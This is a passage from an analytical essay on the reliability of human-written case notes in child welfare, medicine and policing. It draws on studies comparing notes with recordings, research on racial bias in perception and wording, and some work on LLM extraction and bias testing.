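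Case notes are hard to interpret when they don't mention something. In their 2019 study, Perron and colleagues assumed that if a worker didn't mention drugs or alcohol, there was no substance problem. They acknowledge that this probably makes their estimates too low. The Swiss study likewise combined "cooperation present" with "no evidence", so a father the worker wrote nothing about is in the same category as one who came to every meeting. The categories were combined partly because the experts had trouble telling them apart. Social workers there tended to document resistance and mention cooperation only occasionally.

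Extraction can also remove the information a reader needs to judge whether a statement is true. Perron and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to mark a substance "present" if the text contained any clear mention of it, including concerns about it or treatment for it. Suppose one mother failed a drug test last week, a second has taken methadone for five years and uses nothing else, and a third has a neighbour who suspects her of using heroin. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would mark all three "opioid: present", even though the original notes distinguished between them. The software also returned the phrases behind each answer, and reviewers judged 90.5 per cent of these phrases relevant, so a reader could check the answers unless they had received only the finished spreadsheet.

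To test for bias, Relins and colleagues took 100 police narratives and produced 1,500 versions that differed only in the race and sex of the person described. The changes made little difference to the models' answers. The largest effect was a shift of 5.4 percentage points in the probability of a flag. This is good evidence that the models treat the same words in much the same way whoever they describe. But the experiment held the words fixed, so it did not test for bias in the writing itself. An officer who perceives two people differently will write different words about them.

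### Notes as an imperfect instrument

A more moderate defence of case notes is that, although some are false, replacing them with structured data, the obvious alternative, would not remove human error, because people enter that data too. An audit that Perron and colleagues cite found that 37 per cent of Michigan cases had improper risk assignments because of errors by staff or software.

Fixed fields can also miss most of what they are meant to count. Relins and colleagues cite a review of 15 North American studies on what share of police calls involve people with mental disorders. The estimate was 1 per cent from dispatchers' codes, 6 per cent from surveys of officers and 9 per cent from researchers who observed the calls. The studies covered different places and calls, so the gap doesn't measure the dispatchers' error exactly, but it suggests that a fixed code can be a worse record than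 an unstructured human account.

On this view, a note is useful if it improves on what the agency would know without it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 parents under investigation use methamphetamine. Workers record it for 160 of the 200, and wrongly record it for 40 of the other 800. Without the notes, the best estimate for any parent is 20 per cent. If the worker has recorded methamphetamine, the estimate rises to 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. If not, it falls to 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. The notes are wrong about 80 parents but still far better than no notes, although errors have more complicated effects once somebody trains a model on them. Notes can also be useful for following a case, and *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* tested software that tracks families' progress towards their goals.

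The calculation depends on knowing the 160 and the 40, which have to come from an independent measure, such as a laboratory test, because the notes alone can't supply them. The agency would have to test parents whose notes don't mention drugs as well as those whose notes do, to find the 40 users the workers missed. It would also have to test them close to the time of the visit, since a parent who was using in March may have stopped by May. If workers had already seen the results and copied them into the notes, a close match would show that they copy accurately, not that they can recognise drug use themselves.

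A single error rate may also hide differences between groups. Suppose the 200 users include 100 Black parents and 100 white parents, and workers record methamphetamine use for 95 of the Black parents but only 65 of the white parents. The total is still 160, so an agency that checked only the total would assume that workers record use for 80% of the users in each group, which is too low for the Black parents and too high for the white parents.

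## How notes compare with independent records of the same events

Most studies that compare a note with a second record of the same encounter come from medicine, where researchers have recorded consultations, and policing, where many officers wear cameras.

A note can differ from a recording in two main ways. It can omit something that happened, such as the boy's mother showing the investigator an eviction notice, or include something that didn't, such as a smoke alarm check the investigator never made. Readers should be slow to conclude anything from a missing entry if omissions are common, and should doubt the entries that are there if false ones are common.

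### What doctors leave out

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Saul Weiner and colleagues published in 2020. Eight trained actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 36 physicians. Over 105 visits, the physicians failed to document 455 findings and documented 181 that were false, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false entries per visit. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of findings the physicians recorded correctly.

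Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. Clinicians then picked out the points that could seriously affect a patient's progress if nobody wrote them down. Of 1,230 such points, the junior doctors who took the notes recorded 832 correctly, omitted 348 and got 50 wrong. Omissions were about seven times as common as errors, though some of the errors were alarming. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but the doctor wrote that she denied nausea and was "feeling well in herself".

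Doctors leave out some kinds of event far more often than others. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, covers studies that checked medical records against observers or audio recordings. In one of them, the records showed 83 per cent of the blood pressure measurements that took place, but only 31 per cent of the conversations about giving up smoking and 29 per cent of those about alcohol. Doctors rarely recorded any of the three when it had not happened. For example, when a doctor had not given advice on smoking, the record showed none 99 per cent of the time.

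Suppose doctors advise 300 of 1,000 smokers to quit. At those rates, the records mention the advice for 93 of the 300, and wrongly mention it for 7 of the other 700. A reader who finds the advice in a record can be 93 per cent sure that the doctor gave it. But of the 900 patients whose records don't mention the advice, 207, or 23 per cent, received it. The rate among all 1,000 smokers is 30 per cent, so a reader learns very little from a missing entry. This is a problem for studies that count a missing entry as a "no", as Perron and colleagues did in 2019.

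It may also matter who brings a subject up. Weiner, Flanagan and their team filmed 49 primary-care visits at clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They report that when clinicians raised psychosocial issues, 92 per cent of notes recorded all of them, but when patients raised them, only 45 per cent of notes did. Patients may have raised more issues, which would explain some of the gap because there was more to leave out. Still, if caseworkers have the same habit, a file will cover the agency's questions more fully than the mother's worries.

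### What doctors write that didn't happen

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) mainly measured false entries. Observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 encounters, recording the conversations and ticking off each step of the physical examinations. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. Three other doctors withdrew their data when the researchers revealed the real purpose.

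Emergency doctors are supposed to ask about symptoms in different body systems, such as the heart or the skin. In one comparison, nine doctors documented 1,961 of these enquiries, and recordings confirmed 755 (38.5 per cent). The doctors also documented 1,429 examinations that an observer could have seen, and observers confirmed 760 (53.2 per cent).

These figures slightly overstate how inaccurate the notes were. Many doctors had used a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all fourteen. Without that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54.2 per cent of the documented enquiries. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick examination that another doctor would have noticed.

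The false entries were also concentrated in examinations of parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of the 55 documented examinations of the area complained about, compared with 27 of the 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. An average error rate for the whole note would hide this difference, which is a reason to treat notes as more reliable for some statements than for others.

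Berdahl and colleagues suspect two causes, although they couldn't test either properly. One is that US payment rules have tied doctors' fees to documentation since 1995, and the other is that record software can fill in standard text automatically. Child welfare agencies don't have the same payment rules, but they do require workers to document certain topics. A worker who must record at every visit that she discussed safe sleeping for the baby may eventually paste in the sentence whether or not she had the discussion.

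### Some writers are much better than others

The ward-round study also supports Moon and colleagues' complaint that a file depends on who wrote it. The junior doctors' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5 to 88.9 per cent, and their length of experience didn't explain the difference.

The junior doctors' scores would vary somewhat by chance even if they were all equally good at taking notes. The typical junior doctor documented seven rounds, which would contain about 64 major points. If everyone's true accuracy were 68 per cent, most doctors with that many points would score between about 56 and 79 per cent. The actual range was much wider, and who took the notes also mattered in the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for the patient's age and several other factors.

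### Police reports and body cameras

A police officer can also leave an encounter unreported. In *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, a study that Denerstein (2025) submitted to a federal court, retired judges compared New York officers' body-camera footage with their paperwork. A person is legally stopped if a reasonable person in their position would not feel free to leave, and officers must file a report on everyone they stop. In encounters that the officers themselves had recorded as stops, they filed no report for 23 per cent of the people they stopped.

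The judges also watched encounters that officers had labelled "low-level", meaning that they had supposedly stopped nobody, and found an unreported stop in 3 per cent. Officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters during the two months of the study, so 3 per cent would be about 6,000 encounters. Vital City puts under-reporting above 50 per cent in units that go looking for people to stop and search. A model trained on stop reports would have no data on these missing stops.

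Those figures don't show whether the reports officers filed were accurate. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to answering that by comparing recordings of 15 witness interviews in the United Kingdom with the statements officers wrote from them. Of the 3,572 details in the recordings and statements, 2,365 matched. Officers omitted 520 details, added 252 that the witness hadn't mentioned, distorted 209 and contradicted the witness on 10. The rest were facts the officer already knew, such as an address.

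All 15 statements contained errors, although one contained 105 of the 252 additions. Some changes made the evidence sound stronger. A "few of the lads" became a "gang of youths", and one officer left out a witness's remark about not having seen any damage. Every witness had signed their statement as accurate. A parent's signature on an agency document is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, particularly if the parent is frightened or in a hurry.

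Some errors in notes come from memory. In Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues' *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, 11 officers dealt with a staged domestic dispute, then a traffic stop and a theft report added as distractions. They wrote up the dispute from memory, then corrected their reports after watching their own footage. On average, they corrected 2.63 minor errors, 5.4 moderate ones and 0.9 major ones. Leaving out a use of force would have counted as major. The result suited the cameras' manufacturer, which paid for the study and had ties to several of the researchers. But the officers wrote their reports on the same day, while a Florida caseworker has two business days.

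A report can summarize an encounter accurately and still leave out something important. *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) presents an analysis of 1,770 encounters in which officers had reported asking for consent to a search. In transcripts of the footage, the word "consent" appeared in only 12.7 per cent of these encounters, and "search" in about 46 per cent. Officers often asked instead whether they could "check", or whether the person would "mind". The transcription software made mistakes, but even after allowing generously for them, the researchers estimate that at least three-quarters of the encounters didn't include the word "consent".

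When a police officer says to someone on the pavement, "You don't mind if I take a look?", the written record may fairly say that the officer "asked for consent to search", but the person may not have realised they could refuse. The same could be true of a mother who, according to a case note, "agreed" to parenting classes. A recording would at least show what the worker had asked her.

Recordings also have limits. Researchers who ran a field experiment on police reports caution, in an article for Police1, that footage isn't necessarily right when it appears to conflict with a report. A camera may be pointing at a wall when the officer sees somebody reach for a knife. A recording of an interview also shows only what the witness said, not whether it was true. If a mother tells an investigator that she has never used heroin, a tape can prove that the investigator quoted her correctly, but checking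 her claim would take a drug test or similar evidence.

### Interviews with children

Researchers have compared notes with recordings in one part of child protection, the formal interview with a child who may have been abused. *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared the two for 20 interviews in Israel. The investigators were trying to write down everything, but their notes missed 57 per cent of what they themselves had said and 25 per cent of the relevant details the children gave.

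The notes were also often wrong about which questions had produced the details. Investigators attributed only 44 per cent of the details to the right kind of question, and they systematically credited open questions with answers that more focused questions had produced. For example, a child might say yes when asked, "Did he hit you with the belt?" If the note reads as though the child mentioned the belt after being asked what happened, the child's account looks more spontaneous, and so more convincing, than it was. This can happen without anyone lying, and because the error is systematic, more notes of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out.

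Berliner and Lieb (2001), in *Child Sexual Abuse Investigations*, studied 92 cases in Washington State. Some workers recorded their interviews electronically and others took near-verbatim notes. The recordings contained almost five times as many questions as the notes. This is weaker evidence than the Israeli study because the recordings and notes came from different interviews, mostly at different offices, and some workers may have asked more questions. One specialist interviewer's notes contained about as many questions as the recordings, so practice may make notes much more complete.

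Both studies covered interviews in which the writer knew that the exact words mattered. Neither compared a recording with an ordinary home-visit note, a summary that the worker may write days later.

### The Washington risk assessment

In ordinary casework, researchers can instead compare two records that the same worker made. Workers in Washington State scored families from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk) on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), and also wrote narratives. An earlier research project had numerically coded the risks described in the narratives of 2,000 cases. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared those codes with the WARM scores for the same families.

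They calculated two kinds of mismatch. In the first, the narrative described a risk but the worker had marked "no risk" on the form. In the second, the narrative explicitly described no risk but the worker had scored it as moderate or higher. These are some of the results:

| Item | Risk in the narrative, "no risk" on the form | No risk in the narrative, moderate or higher on the form |
|---|---|---|
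| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first percentage means that for every 100 narratives describing an unsafe home, about 32 of the matching forms recorded no risk. Either record could be wrong in those 32 cases, so the percentage doesn't show that the form missed a third of unsafe homes. If all 100 homes were unsafe, the forms were wrong 32 times. If only 68 were unsafe, the narratives could have been wrong 32 times and the forms not at all. A mixture of the two kinds of error would produce the same percentage. Saxena and colleagues warn that the percentages don't measure WARM's accuracy, because the same caseworker produced both records.

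If two records give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. But agreement doesn't put an upper limit on error, because an investigator who mistakes a tired mother for an uninterested one will probably put the mistake in both records, and they will match.

Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because a worker can assess different things in the form and the narrative. In the researchers' example, a worker scores the risk as high because sexual abuse took place, then writes that there is no continuing risk because the caregiver has protected the child. Similarly, the figure for children who can't protect themselves may be large because a worker could reasonably score any two-year-old as unable to protect himself, while writing that nobody in the home is a threat to him. The worker may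 also have completed the two records at different times, and the people who coded the narratives may have misread some of them.

The study found another reason not to treat a form as an independent check on a note. Workers' scores for a parent's cooperation with the agency correlated at 0.5 or more with some of their other subjective scores for the parent's care. In a model of the overall risk rating, each extra risk point for poor cooperation multiplied the odds of a risky rating by about 1.5. Parents who refuse help may really take worse care of their children, or a worker who has had an unpleasant visit may mark the parent down on everything. The WARM scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a second worker's scores might.

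### Two people judging the same case

The most direct version of that test would have two workers visit the same family and write separate notes before talking to each other. Saxena and colleagues say that caseworkers' impressions of a family's risk vary widely, but they take this from earlier research and don't measure it. The two police officers in Roberts's book are only one case.

The New York study gives some idea of how much people can disagree even when they have the same recording. The retired judges had years of experience with the law on stops and searches, and the study classified a stop as constitutional or unconstitutional only when two of them agreed. They reached no consensus on 7 per cent of stops. Police supervisors differed from the judges far more. Of 1,178 stops that officers had reported, the supervisors found that 11 lacked the reasonable suspicion the law requires,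 while the judges found that 117 did.

The judges' 7 per cent is probably a favourable figure for this kind of judgment, since they were applying a legal test they all knew well. Caseworkers have no comparable test for whether a mother is "receptive". The gap between judges and supervisors suggests that a reviewer's position can matter as much as the evidence, so a supervisor's approval may not prove that a note is sound.

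### How far this applies to home visits

Omissions outnumbered false entries in the experiment with actors, on the ward rounds and in the witness statements. The same is probably true of caseworkers' notes, because the likely reasons also apply to casework. It is hard to listen, think of the next question and remember the last answer at once. A caseworker also has to watch the children, and may have several more visits to make before she can write anything down.

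The percentages from the medical studies don't apply directly to social work notes. The emergency encounters lasted a median of 6.6 minutes, whereas an investigator may spend fifty minutes in a home and couldn't record everything. An omission rate is also meaningful only if people agree on what a note should contain. The surgeons had a fairly clear idea of what was major, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery, but social workers might disagree about whether a child's silence in the car counts as major.

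An audio recording can capture most of a medical consultation, but on a home visit it would miss the empty refrigerator and the boy's expression when his mother's boyfriend walks in. Video would capture more of this. It could also show that the mother looked at her phone for most of the visit, or that she fell asleep, but no recording could establish whether she was uninterested in her son.

Recording home visits would also change them. In Berliner and Lieb's study, workers found it practical to record interviews, and the children were generally comfortable, though slightly more distressed than children whose interviewers took notes. But lawyers could obtain the tapes, and a mother who knew that might say much less during a recorded home visit than to a worker taking notes.

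## Whether race changes what observers see and write down

A recording can show whether one note matches one visit, but detecting differential error by race requires comparing notes on Black and white families whose homes were alike.

A caseworker might call a sink full of dishes "lived-in" at a white family's home and "unsanitary" at a Black family's. Race may have affected her perception, so that the Black family's sink looked dirtier to her. Or she may have seen two equally dirty sinks and picked a harsher word for one of them, which is biased wording. A caseworker could also describe both homes the same way but recommend foster care for only one family's child, which is a biased decision. Evidence of one of these problems isn't evidence of the others. If an agency removes too many Black children, for example, its notes about Black families may still be accurate.

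Jennifer Eberhardt, a social psychologist at Stanford University, has done some of the best-known research on how race affects perception, and wrote about the subject for general readers in her 2019 book *Biased*. The experiments described here concern weapons, houses, school records and traffic stops, not child-welfare notes, so they apply to home visits only by analogy.

### Faces and blurred objects

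*Seeing Black* (Eberhardt, Goff and colleagues, 2004) reports five studies with undergraduates and police officers. In the best-known one, described in Stanford Magazine's *A Hard Look at How We See Race* (2015), students watched a screen that flashed Black or white faces too quickly for them to notice. They then tried to identify a blurry image as it came into focus frame by frame. Students shown Black faces recognised crime-related objects, such as guns, sooner than students shown white faces. The faces made hardly any difference to how soon they recognised everyday objects.

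The effect also ran in the other direction. Prompting people to think about crime drew their attention to Black male faces. This happened with police officers too, and they were likely to remember the face as more stereotypically Black than it was. Thinking about basketball also drew attention to Black faces, so the association isn't only with danger.

But recognising a real gun a little sooner isn't a mistake. For case notes, we need to know whether race leads people to see something that isn't there, and two later experiments on this had different results.

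*Stereotypic Vision*, by Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, describes a 2005 experiment by Keith Payne and two colleagues. Participants glimpsed a Black or white face, then a gun or a tool, and had half a second to say which object it was. In this kind of task, people mistake tools for guns more often after a Black face. Payne also let participants answer again without a time limit. Their second answers were almost perfect, and the few remaining errors were unrelated to race. Participants who had first called a tool a gun had apparently seen it correctly and pressed the wrong button in their hurry.

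Correll and colleagues repeated the test with busier pictures. In their video game, 58 volunteers, none of them Black, saw a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, for 175 milliseconds. They had to decide quickly whether to shoot, then answer again in their own time. Even in their unhurried answers, they shot 28.4 per cent of unarmed Black men and 25.0 per cent of unarmed white men. They also failed to shoot 17.2 per cent of armed white men, compared with 14.7 per cent of armed Black men. The researchers conclude that some participants had misperceived the object. They suggest their results differ from Payne's because the object was hard to see, taking up about 0.2 per cent of the picture.

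The racial gap was small compared with the overall error rate, since volunteers also wrongly shot about a quarter of the unarmed white men. But the gap remained when volunteers had time to think, because the extra time didn't let them look again.

An investigator who notices a bottle on a kitchen counter can walk over and read the label, so for objects like that a home visit resembles Payne's experiment. If she writes up Friday's visit on Tuesday, she has only her memory of the bottle. She also can't replay a brief event, such as a mother pulling her son away from the stove. Correll and colleagues mention a 1976 experiment in which people watched a video of one person shoving another, and the shove seemed more aggressive to them when the person doing it was Black. I expect race to affect notes about a grab or a glare more than notes about whether the refrigerator was empty.

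Professional experience may reduce racial bias. Police officers showed less of it than members of the public in the same shooting game, perhaps because they train regularly on such decisions. But officers in training learn of a mistake within seconds, while an investigator may never find out whether the white powder on the table was sugar.

### The same house with different owners

Judging a house is closer to an investigator's work. In *Polluting Black Space*, Bonam, Bergsieker and Eberhardt first asked 198 American adults how most Americans would describe the areas where Black people live. Fifty-three per cent mentioned poverty, 37 per cent mentioned run-down conditions, and 30 per cent mentioned dirtiness. Because the question was about other people's beliefs, the answers show that participants knew the stereotype, not necessarily that they held it.

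The researchers then recruited people through real estate advertisements in the San Francisco Bay Area and showed them photographs of a suburban house for sale. Everyone saw the same rooms, but half saw a Black family in the living room and half saw a white family. On a seven-point scale, the 30 participants in the final sample rated the house an average of 4.50 with the Black family and 5.35 with the white family.

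Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary:

*d* = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

Here *d* was 0.85. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the white family would rate the house higher than a random person who saw the Black family about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. But with only 15 people in each group, the estimate is very rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1, which is almost no effect, to about 1.6, which is a very large one.

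A larger experiment gave a smaller estimate. In it, 206 white Americans saw the same house without a family and were told that the neighbourhood's largest racial group was either Black or white. Ratings averaged 4.81 for the Black neighbourhood and 5.13 for the white one, a *d* of 0.30, or about 58 per cent in the comparison above. Participants valued the house at $116,860 in the Black neighbourhood and $138,768 in the white one. They never saw an owner, so this gap of nearly $22,000 reflects the neighbourhood's racial makeup and not the owner's race.

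Both experiments are useful here because they held the visible evidence constant. But participants judged how appealing the house was and were not asked to describe the pictures. Much of the effect also seems to have come from what they assumed about the surrounding neighbourhood. People who saw the Black family expected worse city services, less safety and poorer upkeep there, although they had no information about the area.

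An investigator has just walked through the neighbourhood, so she has less to imagine than participants in the housing experiments, but she still has to guess whether the kitchen is always this messy or whether the boy can safely walk to school. The experiments give some reason to distrust a note describing a Black family's street as "unsafe" or their home as "run-down", and much less reason to distrust one recording two beds for four children.

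### What teachers wrote about the same behaviour

A more direct test is to show observers the same event, change only the race of the person in it, and ask for a written description. *Educator biases and organizational climates, together, produce racially disparate school discipline* (Owens, 2023) reports such an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers at nearly 300 US schools. Black, white and Latino teenage actors performed the same misbehaviour on video: slamming a door, texting during a test, or throwing a pencil into a bin and crumpling a test booklet. Each teacher watched one randomly chosen video, described what the boy had done, and said whether they would send him to the principal's office.

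The researchers scored the descriptions for blame, counting words such as "disobedient" or "disrespectful" as blaming and "defeated" as sympathetic. Teachers used significantly more blaming language for the Black boys than for the white or Latino boys. They were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to say they would send a Black boy to the principal than a white boy.

This is the best evidence here that race can change what an observer writes about the same event. But it doesn't show whether race changed the perception or the wording, because a teacher who wrote "disrespectful" may have seen more disrespect or chosen a harsher word. Different boys also played the role, so their performances may have varied slightly. The study used 11 actors, according to The Society Pages, which makes it less likely that one boy's manner produced the result.

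The blaming language accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in referrals, or between one and two percentage points. Even when teachers viewed the behaviour equally negatively, they were more likely to send the Black boy to the office. If caseworkers behave similarly, removing every loaded word from an agency's notes would leave most of the unequal treatment in place, and searching the notes for loaded words would reveal little of it.

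The Society Pages reports that blame also varied with the teacher's own race, and that white teachers, on average, blamed Black boys more than white boys. Owens found that teachers at schools with many Black and Latino students used more blaming language regardless of the race of the boy in the video. Similarly, an office that mostly investigates poor Black families might write harshly about everyone, and comparing Black and white families within that office would not reveal this.

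### How a second incident changes the reading of a file

Race can also affect how people read a record, even if the record is accurate. Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt gave schoolteachers a fictional student's disciplinary file containing two minor offences. They randomly gave the boy a name that suggested he was Black, such as DeShawn, or white, such as Greg (Stanford News, *Teachers more likely to label black students as troublemakers, Stanford research shows*, 2015). Fifty-three teachers took part in one experiment and 191 in another.

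After the first offence, the teachers viewed the two boys similarly. After the second, they rated the Black boy 25 per cent more troublesome and recommended 30 per cent harsher discipline, according to Science News Explores' *How schools can reduce excessive discipline of their Black students*. They were also more likely to see his behaviour as part of a pattern. Moeny (2015), in *Students' Race Affects How Teachers Judge Misbehavior, Study Says*, reports that teachers who were more certain the student was Black were more likely to consider him a troublemaker.

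A child-welfare file records a series of incidents, and how a caseworker interprets them may depend on the family's race. Suppose a file correctly records that a mother missed clinic appointments in March and April. A new caseworker may see two accidents if the mother is white, but a pattern of neglect if she is Black. If the caseworker then visits the home expecting neglect, that expectation may affect what the caseworker notices and writes down.

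Later experiments support the general finding better than the detail about the second offence. In *School Deferred*, Jarvis and Okonofua (2019) report a preregistered experiment, one whose predictions were published beforehand, in which principals recommended harsher discipline for Black students after the first incident as well as the second. In *When policy and psychology meet*, Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond (2020) say they also replicated the basic experiment, but they were mainly testing ways to reduce the effects of bias, and their first experiment included no white student for comparison.

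All these teachers and principals judged a boy they had never met. Okonofua and colleagues cite research showing that bias has less influence when people know more about the individual. If that holds for casework, bias should be a bigger problem for investigators than for family-preservation workers, who get to know a family.

### How an observer can change the event

In the research described so far, different people observed the same event. An investigator on a home visit also takes part in the event they observe. Stanford News (2017) describes a study, co-authored by Eberhardt, of 981 traffic stops by Oakland police in one month. The researchers developed software to measure how respectful the officers' language was in transcripts of body-camera footage. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, even after the researchers allowed for the officer's race, the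 severity of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop.

This study measured what officers said, not what they saw or wrote in their reports. But speech can affect a note in a way that the other experiments can't detect. If an investigator speaks curtly to a mother, she may answer curtly, and the investigator may then write, "Mother was short with worker." A recording would confirm that the note was accurate, but a reader would be wrong to treat it as evidence of what the mother is usually like.

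### Decisions about children at equal risk

Child welfare research has better evidence on decisions than on perception. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 53 per cent of Black children in the United States experience a maltreatment investigation by the age of 18, compared with 28 per cent of white children. Ten per cent of Black children and 5 per cent of white children spend time in foster care.

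These gaps don't prove bias, because the children's circumstances may differ. Drake and colleagues (2011) attribute the disparities to differences in risk. Font, Berger and Slack (2012) found no difference by the child's race after adjusting for other features of the case. On this evidence, agencies may remove more Black children because more of them live in dangerous conditions, and those conditions may result from discrimination in housing or work.

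Adjusting for case features can also hide bias, particularly if the features come from workers' own records. Suppose workers visit 100 Black and 100 white families with identical homes. They rate 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families as high risk, then remove the children from half the high-risk homes and none of the others. They have then removed children from 20 Black families and 10 white ones. But a researcher who compares only families with the same rating will miss the bias in the ratings and conclude that race made no difference, because the removal rate among high-risk families is 50 per cent for both races.

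Baron and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing children with the same potential for maltreatment at home, regardless of what workers wrote about them. They analysed more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan from 2008 to 2019. They used a new investigation within six months as a proxy for future maltreatment.

Nobody knows what would have happened at home to a child who went into foster care. Baron and colleagues can estimate it because Michigan assigns calls to screeners, and cases to investigators, almost at random. Some of these workers hardly ever send a child into care, so nearly all the children they handle stay at home. Because assignment is almost random, these children should resemble those other workers handle. The share of them who face a new investigation therefore indicates, for each race, how many children would have faced one if every child had stayed at home.

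The rest is subtraction. In the made-up example below, the low-placing workers' cases imply that 200 of every 1,000 children would face a new investigation if they all stayed at home:

| | 1,000 Black children | 1,000 white children |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in foster care | 24 | 16 |
| Stayed at home and faced a new investigation | 184 | 192 |
| Would have faced one if all had stayed at home | 200 | 200 |
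| Placed children who would have faced one | 200 − 184 = 16 | 200 − 192 = 8 |
| Placement rate among these higher-risk children | 16 / 200 = 8% | 8 / 200 = 4% |
| Placement rate among the other 800 children | 8 / 800 = 1% | 8 / 800 = 1% |

I chose the counts to produce the 8 and 4 per cent that the researchers found for higher-risk children. Among lower-risk children, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Overall, calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 per cent of this gap and investigators for the rest.

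In Michigan, the racial gap in foster care placements concerned children who probably weren't safe at home, whereas the usual complaint is that agencies take Black children who would have been safe there. Earlier research in the state found that such higher-risk children, Black and white, did better in foster care, so the agency may have harmed white children by leaving them at home. Investigators were also less likely to place higher-risk children of their own race, and most investigators were white.

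Of the two descriptions of the sink, the mistaken one may be "lived-in" rather than "unsanitary", written by a worker who gave a white family too much benefit of the doubt.

Baron and colleagues estimated a gap in investigators' decisions nearly 70 per cent larger than the one they found by adjusting for recorded characteristics in the usual way. So an adjusted comparison that finds no gap, like Font's, isn't strong evidence that workers treat families equally. But a new investigation is an imperfect proxy for maltreatment, because somebody has to report the family again. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily for the same conduct, the Black and white children in the higher-risk group may not face equal danger. The researchers got similar results with a wide range of other proxies, which is some reassurance, although agency records may share the same weakness.

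The study doesn't examine case notes. An investigator could have described two homes accurately and in the same words but given only the white parents another chance.

### The words in 3.1 million notes

Field and colleagues looked for racial differences in 3,105,071 notes, which cover about ten years of contacts in one US county, up to November 2020. They classed a family as Black or white if workers had recorded more than half of the people involved as that race. This measures race as workers perceived it, which may differ from how the families would describe themselves.

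Workers wrote an average of 1,485 words per referral for Black families and 1,324 for white families. But once a case was open, they wrote more about white families, at 70 words a day compared with 51 for Black families.

The researchers then identified words that were unusually common in notes about each group. They calculated the odds of each word in one group's notes and in all the other notes, took logarithms and compared the results:

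score = (log-odds in one group's notes − log-odds in the other notes) / standard error

They also used a "prior", which pulls the estimates for rare words towards average usage so that a word appearing three times doesn't top the list by luck. To find out what else a worker might have written, they trained software to identify words that appear in similar contexts, and kept the closest ones that were not over-represented for the same group. These are some of their results:

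| More common in notes about | Word | Score | A similar word without that association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black families | belt | 47.4 | paddle |
| Black families | informed | 37.8 | stated |
| Black families | whooped | 24.0 | spanked |
| White families | heroin | 41.9 | crack |
| White families | anxiety | 34.3 | schizophrenia |

The word "whooped" in a case note may come from the person interviewed rather than being the worker's harsher word for "spanked". Workers often quote the people they interview, and Field and colleagues found that notes about Black families often contain African American English, including in sentences without quotation marks. If a boy told the investigator that his uncle "whooped" him, changing the word to "spanked" would make the note less faithful. Florida's instruction to record a child's disclosure as closely as possible would require the boy's word.

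Other differences may reflect different events. "Belt" and "heroin" are presumably more common in notes about one group partly because the allegations differed. But we can't tell from the words whether the families behaved differently or people were quicker to report some of them for the same behaviour.

"Informed" is more likely to reflect a difference in workers' own style, since few mothers say, "I informed my landlord." But it isn't obviously less favorable to the mother than "stated". If anything, "mother informed worker that the heating was off" sounds slightly more trusting. The difference could also arise if, for example, a supervisor at an office in a mostly Black part of the county liked the word "informed". The comparison doesn't match notes by writer, so it can't rule this out.

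The scores are also easy to misread, because a high score means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. With millions of notes, even trivial differences get high scores. For example, if a word appears 100,000 times in 100 million words about one group and 95,000 times in 100 million words about another, the difference is about 5 per cent, but the score would be around 11.

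Field and colleagues give a hypothetical example of more persuasive evidence. If workers used "deplorable" and "disrepair" in similar contexts, but only "deplorable" was more common in notes about Black families' housing, that would suggest that workers described Black families' homes more negatively. It would not be conclusive, because some homes are deplorable. A firmer conclusion would require notes on homes independently found to be in the same condition.

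Clinical notes show a clearer racial difference in negative language. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) used software to search 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at an American academic medical centre for negative descriptions of the patient, such as "resistant" or "noncompliant". After adjusting for social and health characteristics, they found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one such description in their notes.

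Unlike "informed", these words are plainly unfavourable, so the direction of the difference is clear, though its cause is not. A doctor may write "noncompliant" about a patient who skipped his tablets because he couldn't afford them, and "ran out of medication" about another who did the same thing for the same reason. The researchers had the notes but no recordings of the appointments, so they couldn't tell how often patients had behaved differently and how often doctors had described the same behaviour differently.

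## How a writer's error passes into a trained model

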